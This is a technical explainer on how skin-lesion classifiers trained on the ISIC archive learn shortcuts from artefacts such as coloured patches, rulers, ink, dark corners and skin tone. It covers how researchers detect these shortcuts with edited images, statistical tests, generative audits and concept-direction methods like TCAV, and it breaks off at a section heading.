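# Finding dataset bias in skin-lesion classifiers by inspecting their internal activations

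## How a skin-lesion classifier works and how it can learn the wrong cue

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer program that estimates, from a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin, the probability that the mark is cancer. Researchers train these programs on thousands of photographs of marks that doctors have already diagnosed. Many of the photographs also contain a ruler, a line of surgical ink, a coloured sticker, hairs, or dark corners left by the lens, and some of these artefacts appear more often with one diagnosis than with another. A program can therefore reach a good test score partly by recognising the artefacts. Researchers can find out whether it does so by examining the intermediate numbers it computes from the photograph before giving its answer.

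### What a dermatologist looks for

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. It can spread to other organs, but simple surgery can cure it at an early stage. A nevus, the ordinary mole, is a benign growth of the same cells, so the two are easy to confuse. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes nevi as usually symmetric in colour and structure, and melanomas as usually chaotic.

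The ABCDE rule lists five things to check with the naked eye: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours in one lesion, a diameter above about 6 millimetres, and evolution (change over time). A single photograph cannot show evolution, and it shows diameter only if something in the frame gives the scale, which is one reason rulers appear in the pictures.

Dermoscopy is photography through a magnifying, lit lens held to the skin. It brings out structures beneath the surface, in the epidermis, at its junction with the dermis, and in the uppermost dermis (*BenchMD*, 2023). Dermatologists have separate checklists for these images. The three-point version used in *Issues in Melanoma Detection* gives a lesion one point each for asymmetry, an atypical pigment network and blue-white structures. All three signs lie within the lesion, but the surrounding skin can also matter. Maron, Hekler and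 colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* that sun damage and extra blood vessels around a lesion are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer. Reddened skin is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact than a ruler in the image.

### The ISIC archive and its artefacts

Most of these classifiers learn from the public archive of dermoscopic images built by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019). ISIC built the archive for clinical teaching and research on automated diagnosis, and runs public challenges on it. By Tschandl and colleagues' count, the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) gives a more recent count of 81,155 images with the patient's age and sex recorded.

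The training set for the 2019 challenge, still a common benchmark, has 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories. ISIC credits them to three collections: HAM10000, from Vienna and Queensland; BCN20000, from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona; and MSK, from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Each source had its own cameras and patients. The Vienna part of HAM10000 includes scanned film slides and pictures from several digital systems, and its patients came to a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma. In Queensland, one doctor took all the pictures, and most of the patients had heavy sun damage. The way doctors confirmed a diagnosis also varied with the diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues accepted some nevi as benign because they had not changed over a year and a half of monitoring, whereas other lesions went to a pathologist.

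Any visible trace of the source can therefore help predict the label. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the dark corners of dermoscopic images as an example. The shape of the dark ring differs between devices, and so between clinics, which means it can reveal where an image was taken.

Other correlations come from what clinicians do during an examination. Attia and Mukherjee note that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made a rough count in *Interpretations are Useful* and found rulers in 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones. Ink may also be more common beside malignant lesions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) treats dermatologists' skin markings as a possible sign of a lesion's severity.

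Coloured patches, by contrast, are associated with benign lesions, and this association is far stronger. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign ISIC images, or 46%, and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Most of them probably come from a single collection. The ISIC Archive lists a set called "Moles in children" with 9,251 images, all benign, and *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018) reports that the children's images carry colour-coded identifier patches. Nauta and colleagues call the patches colour calibration charts, but their purpose makes no difference to a classifier. In this archive, then, a patch is close to being a label for a child's mole. *S²COPE* (2026), which presents a method for discovering visual concepts, still describes the association in a set of 29,967 ISIC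 images.

The strength of the correlation between an artefact and malignancy depends on which part of the ISIC archive a team uses. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled 2,594 ISIC images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy, yet networks trained on such data still seem biased. They suggest that a network may combine many weak cues, or may detect differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. They consider the second explanation more likely. If they are right, a list of artefacts that people can name will miss some of the bias.

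### From pixels to a score

Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a standard convolutional network. The software resizes a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and sets any negative total to zero. The result is an activation. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values where the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. In this setting, "neuron" usually means one channel.

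Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small square, so that a neuron deep in the network responds to a larger piece of the photograph. Early neurons tend to respond to edges and plain colours, while deeper ones respond to textures and shapes. Those can include a pigment network, and they can equally include a row of ruler ticks. After thirteen convolutional layers, three fully connected layers combine everything into two scores, $z_m$ for malignant and $z_b$ for benign, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

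$$P(\text{malignant}) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m}+e^{z_b}}$$

Rieger and colleagues write the whole network as a chain, with $g_i$ for the operation at layer $i$ and $L$ for the number of layers:

$$f(x) = \text{SoftMax}(g_L(g_{L-1}(\dots g_2(g_1(x)))))$$

An audit of internal activations studies the vector of numbers that the classifier produces at one of its layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the classifier's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whether the helpful cue comes from the lesion or from a sticker.

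A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square tiles, turns each tile into a vector, and uses an operation called attention at every layer to mix information between all the tiles. Its layers also produce activations, so most of the same inspections apply.

### Measuring accuracy

Turning a probability into a decision requires a threshold. Nauta and colleagues set theirs at 0.4, so as to catch more cancers than a threshold of 0.5 would. Three measures recur in this literature:

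- Sensitivity is the share of melanomas (or of all malignant lesions) that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears.
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy is misleading on this archive because most of its images are benign. One query in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* returned 62,439 benign and 8,596 malignant images. A classifier that labeled every one of them benign would be 88% accurate. Many papers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity in a two-class task.

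### What a classifier gains from a patch

A hypothetical archive contains images of 1,000 nevi and 200 melanomas, with a coloured patch beside 400 of the nevi and none of the melanomas. Using the lesion alone, a classifier would correctly identify 70% of nevi, both with and without patches, and 80% of melanomas. The classifier in this example also learns to call every image with a patch benign.

| Classifier relies on | Patched nevi cleared (of 400) | Other nevi cleared (of 600) | Melanomas flagged (of 200) | Specificity | Sensitivity |
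|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 280 | 420 | 160 | 70% | 80% |
| Lesion and patch | 400 | 420 | 160 | 82% | 80% |

Using the patch removes 120 false alarms and adds no errors. The AUC also rises. If it was 0.80 for the lesion alone, and every patched nevus now scores below every melanoma, it becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.88. Training therefore reinforces the use of the patch. The patch has become a shortcut, a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

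Learning the patch cue also affects predictions for images without a patch. Melanomas make up 17% of this archive but 25% of its unpatched images (200 of 800). A classifier that has learned the cue therefore gives unpatched images a higher starting probability of melanoma. In a clinic with the same mix of lesions and no patches, it will tend to flag too many benign lesions as melanoma.

A test set from the same archive does not reveal this problem. Like the training set, it has patches on 40% of its nevi and none of its melanomas, so it contains no melanomas with patches, the one combination on which the rule fails. The classifier's specificity on this test set is 82%.

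Under the all-or-nothing rule, the classifier misses every melanoma photographed beside a patch. A real network combines the effects of the patch and the lesion, so the result depends on the scores. Suppose the lesion alone produces $z_m = 1.2$ and $z_b = -0.3$, a probability of 0.82. If the patch adds 2 to the benign score, the probability falls to 0.38, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.4 misses the melanoma. Nauta and colleagues found errors in this direction when they inserted patches into real images of malignant lesions.

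Leaving patched images out of the test set is not enough to show whether a classifier relies on the patches, because it can also make the test harder. In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, leaving them out lowered specificity from 0.750 to 0.537. But when they retrained the network on images in which software had painted skin over the patches, specificity fell almost as far on the same comparison, from 0.775 to 0.586. Much of the original drop probably came from removing easy lesions, as one would expect if the patched images mostly show children's moles.

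Photographs from other hospitals are a harder test for a classifier. Maron and colleagues trained classifiers on HAM10000 to tell melanoma from nevus and measured a balanced accuracy of 89.4% on held-out images from the same collection. On images from outside sources, it fell to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The cameras, patients and artefacts all differed between the two sets of images, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed to the drop.

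### Encoded and used

Looking inside the network can help to separate them, provided the auditor distinguishes between whether a cue is encoded and whether it is used. A cue is encoded if it can be read from the activations at some layer, and it is used if changing it changes the prediction.

A network can encode a cue without using it. Nauta and colleagues kept VGG16's convolutional layers as they were after earlier training on everyday photographs, and trained only the final layers on skin images. The training on skin images therefore did not change what the convolutional layers encoded about a coloured disc. It could change only how the final layers used that information, so the shortcut arose there.

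Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction in *ICON decomposition* by inserting a synthetic artefact resembling a microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma images in the ISIC 2019 set and training a VGG16 network on each version. When they ran images with the artefact through a network trained without it, the early convolutional layers encoded the artefact, but the signal faded out about four layers before the output. In a network trained with the artefact on 40% of melanomas, the signal stayed strong through to the final scores.

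Linear probes, a common audit tool, blurred this difference. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to see whether a cue can be read from them. Rane and colleagues applied probes to the clean network while increasing how often the artefact and melanoma coincided in the audit images. The importance that the probe assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts tested, although the network had no chance to learn the association. Their own measure stayed below 1% in the last two layers. It would be good for another team to repeat that comparison on natural artefacts as well as inserted ones. Even without a repeat, the probe's result is a false alarm, because the clean network's training history is known.

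An auditor who assumes that a classifier uses every cue encoded in its activations may reject a sound classifier, or try to repair it by deleting activations that also carry information about the lesion. To test directly whether the classifier uses a cue, the auditor can alter the cue in the image and see whether the prediction changes. The result needs careful interpretation, since a network may react to an inserted object merely because its training images contained none. These tests are also limited to cues that someone has already thought of. The auditor therefore has to inspect the activations to find candidate cues, then change the image or the activations to determine which ones the classifier uses.

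## Evidence from test images that these classifiers use artefacts

Experiments with edited test images have already exposed cues that skin-lesion classifiers use. Researchers can use these known cases to check a method that inspects activations, which should at least find the same cues. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used convolutional networks.

### Ink, patches and dark corners

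Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of how these marks affect a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The marks raised the network's melanoma scores and increased its false-positive rate on benign nevi by about 40%, although the ink did not change the nevi themselves.

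The network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma, which would be a shortcut, or the purple strokes may have been unlike the markings in its training images. In either case, the error exposes the patient to a needless biopsy.

Nauta and colleagues could roughly separate the two explanations for coloured patches because they ran the same experiment on two networks. They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into 361 test images of malignant lesions, excluding images in which a patch overlapped the lesion. Their ordinary network caught 88.6% of these cancers without a patch and 19.1% with one. The second network had been retrained with the patches painted over, so it had little opportunity to learn that a patch means benign, but its sensitivity also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%. Painting plain skin over the same area caused no comparable drop, so the patches were not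 simply hiding something important.

Just an unfamiliar object apparently changed about a third of the classifications, compared with about 70% in the network that had learned the rule. The difference between these figures is a fairer estimate of the shortcut's effect than the 70% alone, though the effects of unfamiliarity and the shortcut may not simply add together.

Nauta and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, painting over the patches in benign images. The ordinary network's melanoma probability rose in 99.7% of these images, by 0.27 on average, but its classification changed in only 21.1%. Most of the moles looked benign enough for the network to classify them correctly without the patch. An auditor who only removed artefacts from existing test images would therefore have badly underestimated the danger of the network's reliance on patches.

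The evidence on dark corners is more mixed. Maron and colleagues tested their HAM10000 classifiers on images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which have black corners. The classifiers correctly identified 95.5% of the melanomas but only 30.9% of the nevi. Cropping out the corners raised specificity to 65.8% and lowered sensitivity only slightly, to 93.5%. For classifiers trained on other ISIC images, cropping raised specificity only from 85.4% to 89.4% and lowered sensitivity from 82% to 67.5%. In both cases the classifiers called more images benign after cropping, as they would if they associated black corners with melanoma. But cropping also changes the resolution and can trim the lesion, and Maron and colleagues present their interpretation as a hypothesis.

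Adding dark corners to images avoids that difficulty. To test Moleanalyzer-Pro, FotoFinder's commercial network, researchers took 233 lesion images without dark corners and made three more versions of each, with small, medium and large corners. Large corners significantly reduced specificity, according to a summary by the science publisher JoVE. The effect is in the same direction as the cropping result.

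Not every network reacts this way, however. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes experiments with 6,126 labelled images without dark corners for training and 4,124 with them for testing. When the researchers added dark corners to the training images, the network learned to ignore them. Whether a network uses dark corners as a cue seems to depend on its training images, so a finding about one product does not carry over to another.

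Image quality also affects the scores. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on ISIC images. They first cropped the images by hand because early versions of the networks had used the coloured patches as cues. They then degraded the test images by measured amounts. Heavy blur lowered the melanoma AUC from 0.92 to 0.62 in one network and from 0.91 to 0.72 in the other. A strong shift towards blue lowered it to about 0.81 in both, while changes in colour saturation made almost no difference.

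These losses alone are not evidence of a shortcut, because blur also destroys detail that a sound diagnosis needs. To show that a classifier uses colour balance as a cue, an experimenter must find that a tint consistently shifts its scores towards one diagnosis. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues still treated it as an open question how well a certified commercial network copes with ordinary variation between photographs of the same lesion.

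### Hiding the lesion

Another approach is to remove the lesion and test how well a network can classify what remains of the image. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes experiments that removed information from the images step by step and measured performance at each stage. According to Attia and Mukherjee, a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated on dermatologists.

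A network that is never shown a lesion has to rely on the surroundings, but one given the whole picture may rely on them much less. The experiment therefore shows that the photographs contained a shortcut, but not how much ordinary classifiers use it. It also doesn't identify the cue, because the surroundings include rulers, ink, sun-damaged skin and perhaps the differences between cameras that Bissoto and colleagues later suspected.

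Maron and colleagues did the opposite and kept only the lesion. They trained a second set of HAM10000 classifiers on images in which software had blanked out the surrounding skin. Compared with the classifiers trained on full images, these had slightly lower balanced accuracy on held-out images (87.6% against 89.4%) but much higher balanced accuracy on images from other sources (69.9% against 57.6%). Including the surroundings therefore helped slightly on images from the same source and hurt on images from elsewhere, as expected if the classifiers used them as a shortcut.

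Nearly all of that advantage came from the Portuguese images with the black corners, where blanking out the background raised balanced accuracy from 63.2% to 84.4%. On images from clinics in Munich and Mannheim, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.7% to 71.1%. Maron and colleagues suspect that the software outlined the lesions in these images badly. The average therefore reflects one artefact in one hospital's images more than the effect of backgrounds in general.

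### A statistical test for cues that cannot be cut out

Researchers can paste a sticker into a photograph, but not age or asymmetry. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues used a statistical test for such features that looks for a pattern in the scores without altering the images.

A simple correlation would mislead. If melanoma patients are older than patients with nevi, then age and the melanoma score will rise together even in a classifier that looks only at the lesion. So the test holds the true diagnosis fixed. Among melanomas alone, do the older patients still get different scores? And among nevi alone? With $X$ for the feature, $Y$ for the true diagnosis and $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's output, the classifier counts as using the feature if

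$$X \not\perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y$$

which means that feature and output remain statistically dependent once the diagnosis is known. The simplest version subtracts the average for each diagnosis from both quantities,

$$X_{|Y} = X - E(X \mid Y), \qquad \hat{Y}_{|Y} = \hat{Y} - E(\hat{Y} \mid Y)$$

and measures how much of the variation in the second a straight line through the first can explain. Shuffling the values a thousand times shows how large that figure gets by chance, and the real one has to exceed 99% of the shuffled ones. Because a straight line misses curved relationships, Reimers and colleagues added two nonlinear tests, one based on decision trees and one on kernels, and went by the majority of the three.

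They applied this to 23 classifier outputs: nine from melanoma detectors, six from detectors of seborrheic keratosis (a common benign growth), and the eight diagnostic scores of a scaled-down version of the ensemble that won the 2019 ISIC challenge. As a check, they first tried four features that should not matter, such as the angle of the lesion in the frame. The vote was positive for only two of the 92 combinations of output and feature, both involving the ensemble and the image's position in the ISIC archive. Images from one source are numbered consecutively in the archive, so these two results may reflect a real effect of the source rather than false alarms.

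The medical features came from the ABCD rule, a scoring scheme for dermoscopy in which D stands for dermoscopic structures. All nine melanoma detectors used asymmetry and the border. The team measured the border as $4\pi A/P^2$ for a lesion of area $A$ and perimeter $P$, so a perfect circle scores 1. The ensemble used the border for six of its eight scores and asymmetry for none. Dermoscopic structures passed the vote for at least half of the seborrheic keratosis outputs and hardly any others.

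Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do not use colour, meaning the number of distinct colours in the lesion, but six of the 23 outputs in their table passed the test for using it. These six include three melanoma detectors and the ensemble's scores for melanoma and nevus.

Of the features that should not influence the classifiers, coloured patches passed for 22 of the 23 outputs, the patient's age for 20, skin colour for 14 and sex for four. The 23 outputs are not independent, since many share a training recipe or belong to the same ensemble, but the result for patches agrees with the pasting experiments.

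The method's weak point is its claim that a classifier "uses" a feature, because a positive result shows only that the scores vary with that feature, or with something correlated with it, among lesions of the same diagnosis. Children's moles may themselves differ from adults', and a classifier that responds to that difference will appear to use age, and perhaps patches too. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that features meaningful to people overlap in this way. Another problem is that they measure skin colour from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, where lighting affects the colour as much as pigment does.

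### Altering an image until the verdict changes

In the May 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a generative model to alter a photograph until a classifier's prediction changed. They then asked dermatologists what was different about the image, rather than starting from a list of cues.

They audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic network whose creators said it performed at the level of dermatologists. ModelDerm is an academic classifier from 2018, and a later version is approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. The fifth is a smaller rebuild of the winning entry in the 2020 SIIM-ISIC melanoma competition.

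The generative model receives a photograph and a target band for the classifier's score, one of ten between 0 and 1. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L_G = \lambda_{GAN} L_{GAN} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec} + \lambda_f L_f$$

The first loss is high if a second network can tell the altered picture from a real one. The second is high if running the altered picture back through the model does not recover the original, and this loss also keeps the changes small. The third is high if the audited classifier's score falls outside the target band.

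DeGrave and colleagues changed which real pictures the existing technique compares its altered pictures with, and this affects what the results mean. The older version used only real pictures that had received the same score. If high-scoring lesions also tended to have hair around them, for example, the model altering the pictures could add hair even where the classifier ignored it. The new version uses real pictures of every kind, which removes the pressure to add hair in such cases.

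The model made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which was which. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they could see.

| What changed | Effect on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant in all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
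| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant in DeepDerm and both apps | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, above all in the SIIM-ISIC model | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure; in no guideline |
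| Reddened surrounding skin | Either way | Occurs with melanoma and with benign lookalikes |
| Hair | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs | May hint at the place on the body |
| Prominent skin grooves | More benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at age or place on the body |
| Pink tint over the whole image | Either way | Almost certainly undesirable |

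The medically sound cues were the most prominent. For every classifier, the most common difference was a darker lesion, which appeared in most pairs. The dermatologists and the classifiers also generally agreed on which version looked malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, whose verdicts tended to be the opposite of the dermatologists' on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Agreement with the dermatologists did not guarantee accuracy, since Scanoma agreed with them most but other classifiers made better predictions.

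The cues outside the lesion are the worrying ones, mainly because they shift different classifiers' predictions in opposite directions. If brown spots were simply evidence of sun damage, and so of higher risk, they should shift every classifier's prediction in the same direction.

Because a generative model can change several things at once, DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 ISIC images by controlled amounts. Pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm, whose average output fell by as much as 0.17, and more malignant scores from Scanoma. Both results matched what the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. They show that tint shifts each classifier's scores in a consistent direction, beyond the loss of accuracy that Petrie and colleagues measured. Most of the other cues in the table have no comparable check, because no existing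 tool can, for example, add a pigment network without changing something else.

### Skin tone

A patient's skin tone is not an artefact. A clinic can stop using stickers, but it cannot photograph a lesion without the skin around it. Skin tone may also be useful to a classifier, because the same disease looks different on different skin. For instance, redness often appears purple, brown or grey on dark skin. But a classifier should not raise or lower its estimate of the probability of cancer because of the tone itself.

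In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference between the benign and malignant versions of ordinary photographs, and the malignant version consistently had the darker skin. The effect was strongest in the SIIM-ISIC model, whose training images showed only light skin. The altered pictures cannot show whether these classifiers react to pigment or to dim lighting. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune exposure and colour for light skin.

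All five classifiers also did poorly on 282 images from Stanford clinics that include many patients with dark skin. Rare conditions and hard cases in that set may account for some of the errors.

The main obstacle to better evidence is a lack of suitable test images. The ISIC archive shows mostly light skin, and for a 2026 study Attia and Mukherjee assembled a test set of only 100 dark-skin images from it, half of them melanomas. They also tried to sort images by skin tone automatically, using the colour of the pixels around the lesion, but gave up because many images in the "dark" group were dark due to shadows, hair or the lesion itself. The corner-pixel measure of Reimers and colleagues may have the same problem.

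Attia and Mukherjee trained their main baseline on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions from HAM10000. It scored 84.8% on held-out images from that collection and 64.0% on the dark-skin set. A second baseline, trained on the full collection, where those numbers are very unequal, scored higher on the dark-skin set (82.0%) than on the held-out images (74.3%). The dark-skin set has only 100 images, so chance could move either baseline's score on it by eight or nine points, but that is not enough to explain the reversal. The drop on dark skin therefore depends on the particular classifier and its training set, and does not occur in every network trained on HAM10000.

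They attribute most of the first baseline's failure to images unlike anything in its training data. It scored 81.0% on the 63 dark-skin images whose activations resembled those of the training images, and they argue that it is unfair to blame a model for the rest. The second baseline's results weaken this argument. It was right on about 28 of the remaining 37 images, while the first must have been right on about 13, so a network with this training material could evidently classify most of them. In a clinic, these patients would also get a result from the classifier, like everyone else.

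To isolate the effect of the background, Attia and Mukherjee also placed 150 unaltered lesions on six synthetic skin tones. The first baseline's diagnosis flipped in 19.8% of the swaps, and its predicted probability of melanoma for a typical lesion varied by 0.25 across the six tones. For one benign lesion, the probability rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the background was darkened. The swaps were imperfect because the software's lesion outlines only loosely matched those drawn by dermatologists, and because a lesion from light skin pasted onto dark skin does not look like a real lesion on dark skin.

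CAMEO, the proposed remedy, retrains the classifier on images with repainted backgrounds. It cut the flips to 5.4%, but accuracy on the real dark-skin images rose only from 64.0% to 66.0%. Repainting backgrounds in arbitrary colours protected accuracy on swapped images as well as using realistic skin tones did. The retrained network became less sensitive to backgrounds of any kind, which is useful, but there is little sign that it became better at diagnosing melanoma on dark skin.

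### Where tests on images run out

Pasting, cropping, recolouring and conditional dependence tests all require someone to name the cue beforehand, and usually to label or outline it in thousands of images. New cues turn up only by luck, as when Nauta and colleagues painted over random areas to check their software and noticed that the predicted melanoma probability of a few lesions dropped when this removed a ruler.

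The generative audit searches without a predefined list of cues, and it found some in skin texture and colour balance that nobody had reported in these classifiers. But it can identify only cues that dermatologists can see and describe. The generative model also learns to make changes that are common in its training photographs, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that their results provide little information about rare features, such as coloured patches, the best-documented artefact in the archive.

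All of these methods use only the classifier's scores. They can show that a patch lowers the melanoma score, but not which layer or neurons carry information about the patch to the output. An engineer who wants to remove the cue from a trained network needs to know this.

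## Testing for a suspected cue with concept directions

An auditor who suspects that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers can test this using the activations of a single layer. The auditor finds the direction in which the activations shift when an image contains a ruler, then checks whether shifting them in that direction raises the melanoma score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this procedure for image classifiers in general in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They call the direction a concept activation vector, or CAV, and the test TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". TCAV works on a trained network without retraining and can test any cue that example images can illustrate.

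### From example images to a direction

1. The auditor collects one set of images with a ruler and one set without. The sets can be small: Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 example images of a concept.
2. The auditor runs every image through the classifier and records the activations of one layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, each a map of 14 by 14 values, so each image gives 100,352 numbers. Keeping only the largest value in each channel reduces this to 512 and discards the ruler's position.
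3. The auditor trains a linear probe on these vectors. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts a ruler if the total is positive.
4. The probe's weights, one per activation, themselves form a vector in activation space. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the concept direction $v$.

If the probe also separates images it did not train on, the layer encodes something that distinguishes the two sets, though not necessarily the ruler. If most ruler images show melanomas and most of the others show nevi, the probe can succeed by detecting signs of melanoma.

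An auditor can check a direction by sorting new images by how closely their activations align with it, then looking at both ends of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction reflected suits more than rank. An auditor can also choose the comparison set to avoid a particular confusion. For example, comparing rulers with hairs should give a direction that depends less on thin dark lines in general.

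### The TCAV score

The next step is to connect the direction to the diagnosis. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and $z_m$ the melanoma score before softmax. The auditor computes how fast the score changes as the activations move a tiny distance along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_m(a(x)+\epsilon v) - z_m(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_m(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla z_m$ lists how much the score changes per unit increase in each activation. If $S(x)$ is positive, a little more "ruler" in the activations of that image would raise its melanoma score. The TCAV score is the share of a set of images $X$ for which this happens:

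$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

A score near 1 means that the direction almost always pushes the prediction towards melanoma, and a score near 0 means that it almost always pushes the prediction away. A score of 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues compute the score over images of the class being tested, here melanoma, while other researchers use the images that contain the artefact. The two methods can give different scores because the gradient of a deep network varies from image to image.

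Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, even if the auditor sorted them at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random comparison set each time. They accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test.

TCAV is meant to test whether the network uses a cue that its activations encode. A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations, whereas $S(x)$ also depends on how the rest of the network processes them. But TCAV helps only if $v$ is the direction in which a ruler in the image shifts the activations.

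### Why the probe's weights can point the wrong way

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that a ruler raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the ruler signal lies along $(1,0)$. Something unrelated, such as the brightness of the photograph, raises both neurons together, along $(1,1)$. Four images might then give these activations:

| | No ruler | Ruler |
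|---|---|---|
| Dim photograph | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Bright photograph | (5, 5) | (6, 5) |

The first neuron alone cannot identify the rulers, because a bright photograph without one gives 5 and a dim photograph with one gives 3. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for a ruler and 0 for none. The best probe therefore has weights along $(1,-1)$. These weights are right for detecting a ruler, but they point 45 degrees away from the direction in which a ruler changes the activations, because the negative weight on the second neuron serves only to remove the brightness.

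The difference of class means recovers the true direction. The ruler images average $(4.5, 3.5)$ and the others $(3.5, 3.5)$, which leaves $(1,0)$.

An auditor who uses the probe's weights for TCAV can go wrong in several ways, depending on the gradient of the melanoma score:

| Gradient of the melanoma score | Change along (1,0), the ruler's real effect | Change along (1,−1), the probe's weights | Auditor's error |
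|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | Misses a cue that the classifier uses |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | Reports a cue that the classifier ignores |
| (1, 2) | +1 | −1 | Gets the direction of the effect backwards |

Neuroimaging researchers had already noticed that the weights of linear classifiers mix signal and disturbance in this way. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the point to concept directions and proposed pattern-based directions as a remedy. A least-squares probe predicts the label $t$ from the activations. A pattern-based direction comes from the opposite regression, which predicts the activations from the label:

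$$\text{probe: } \min_{h,b} \sum_i (t_i - h \cdot a_i - b)^2 \qquad \text{pattern: } \min_{h,b} \sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - b \rVert^2$$

The second problem has the solution $h = \operatorname{cov}(a,t)/\operatorname{var}(t)$. For a binary label, $h$ points along the difference between the class means, so it requires no tuning.

Pattern-based directions also avoid a problem caused by differences in scale between neurons. If the neuron that carries the ruler signal has activations a thousand times larger than the other neuron's, a probe needs only a tiny weight on it, so the probe's direction shifts towards the neuron that matters less. Rescaling the activations first would help, but *Navigating Neural Space* notes that people who compute concept directions commonly skip this step.

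To compare the two kinds of direction on real networks, its authors needed cases where they knew the true direction. They inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in the ISIC 2019 set, and altered a set of hand radiographs and a set of synthetic birds in similar ways. They could then make a pair from each image, with and without the artefact, and compare the activations. The pattern-based direction was closer to this true shift in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets, while the probe's weights separated the two groups better, the same trade-off as in the two-neuron example. The first result is perhaps unsurprising, since an average difference between groups ought to resemble an average difference between pairs, but the shift caused by the artefact is what TCAV needs.

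A pattern-based direction can also pick up other features that are correlated with the concept. The means differ by exactly $(1,0)$ only because brightness was equally common with and without a ruler. If the ruler photographs were also half a unit brighter on average, the difference of means would be $(1.5, 0.5)$. This matters for skin images because rulers appear more often beside melanomas in the ISIC archive, so the average difference between images with and without rulers includes some of the difference between melanomas and nevi.

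### Ranking images to find more rulers

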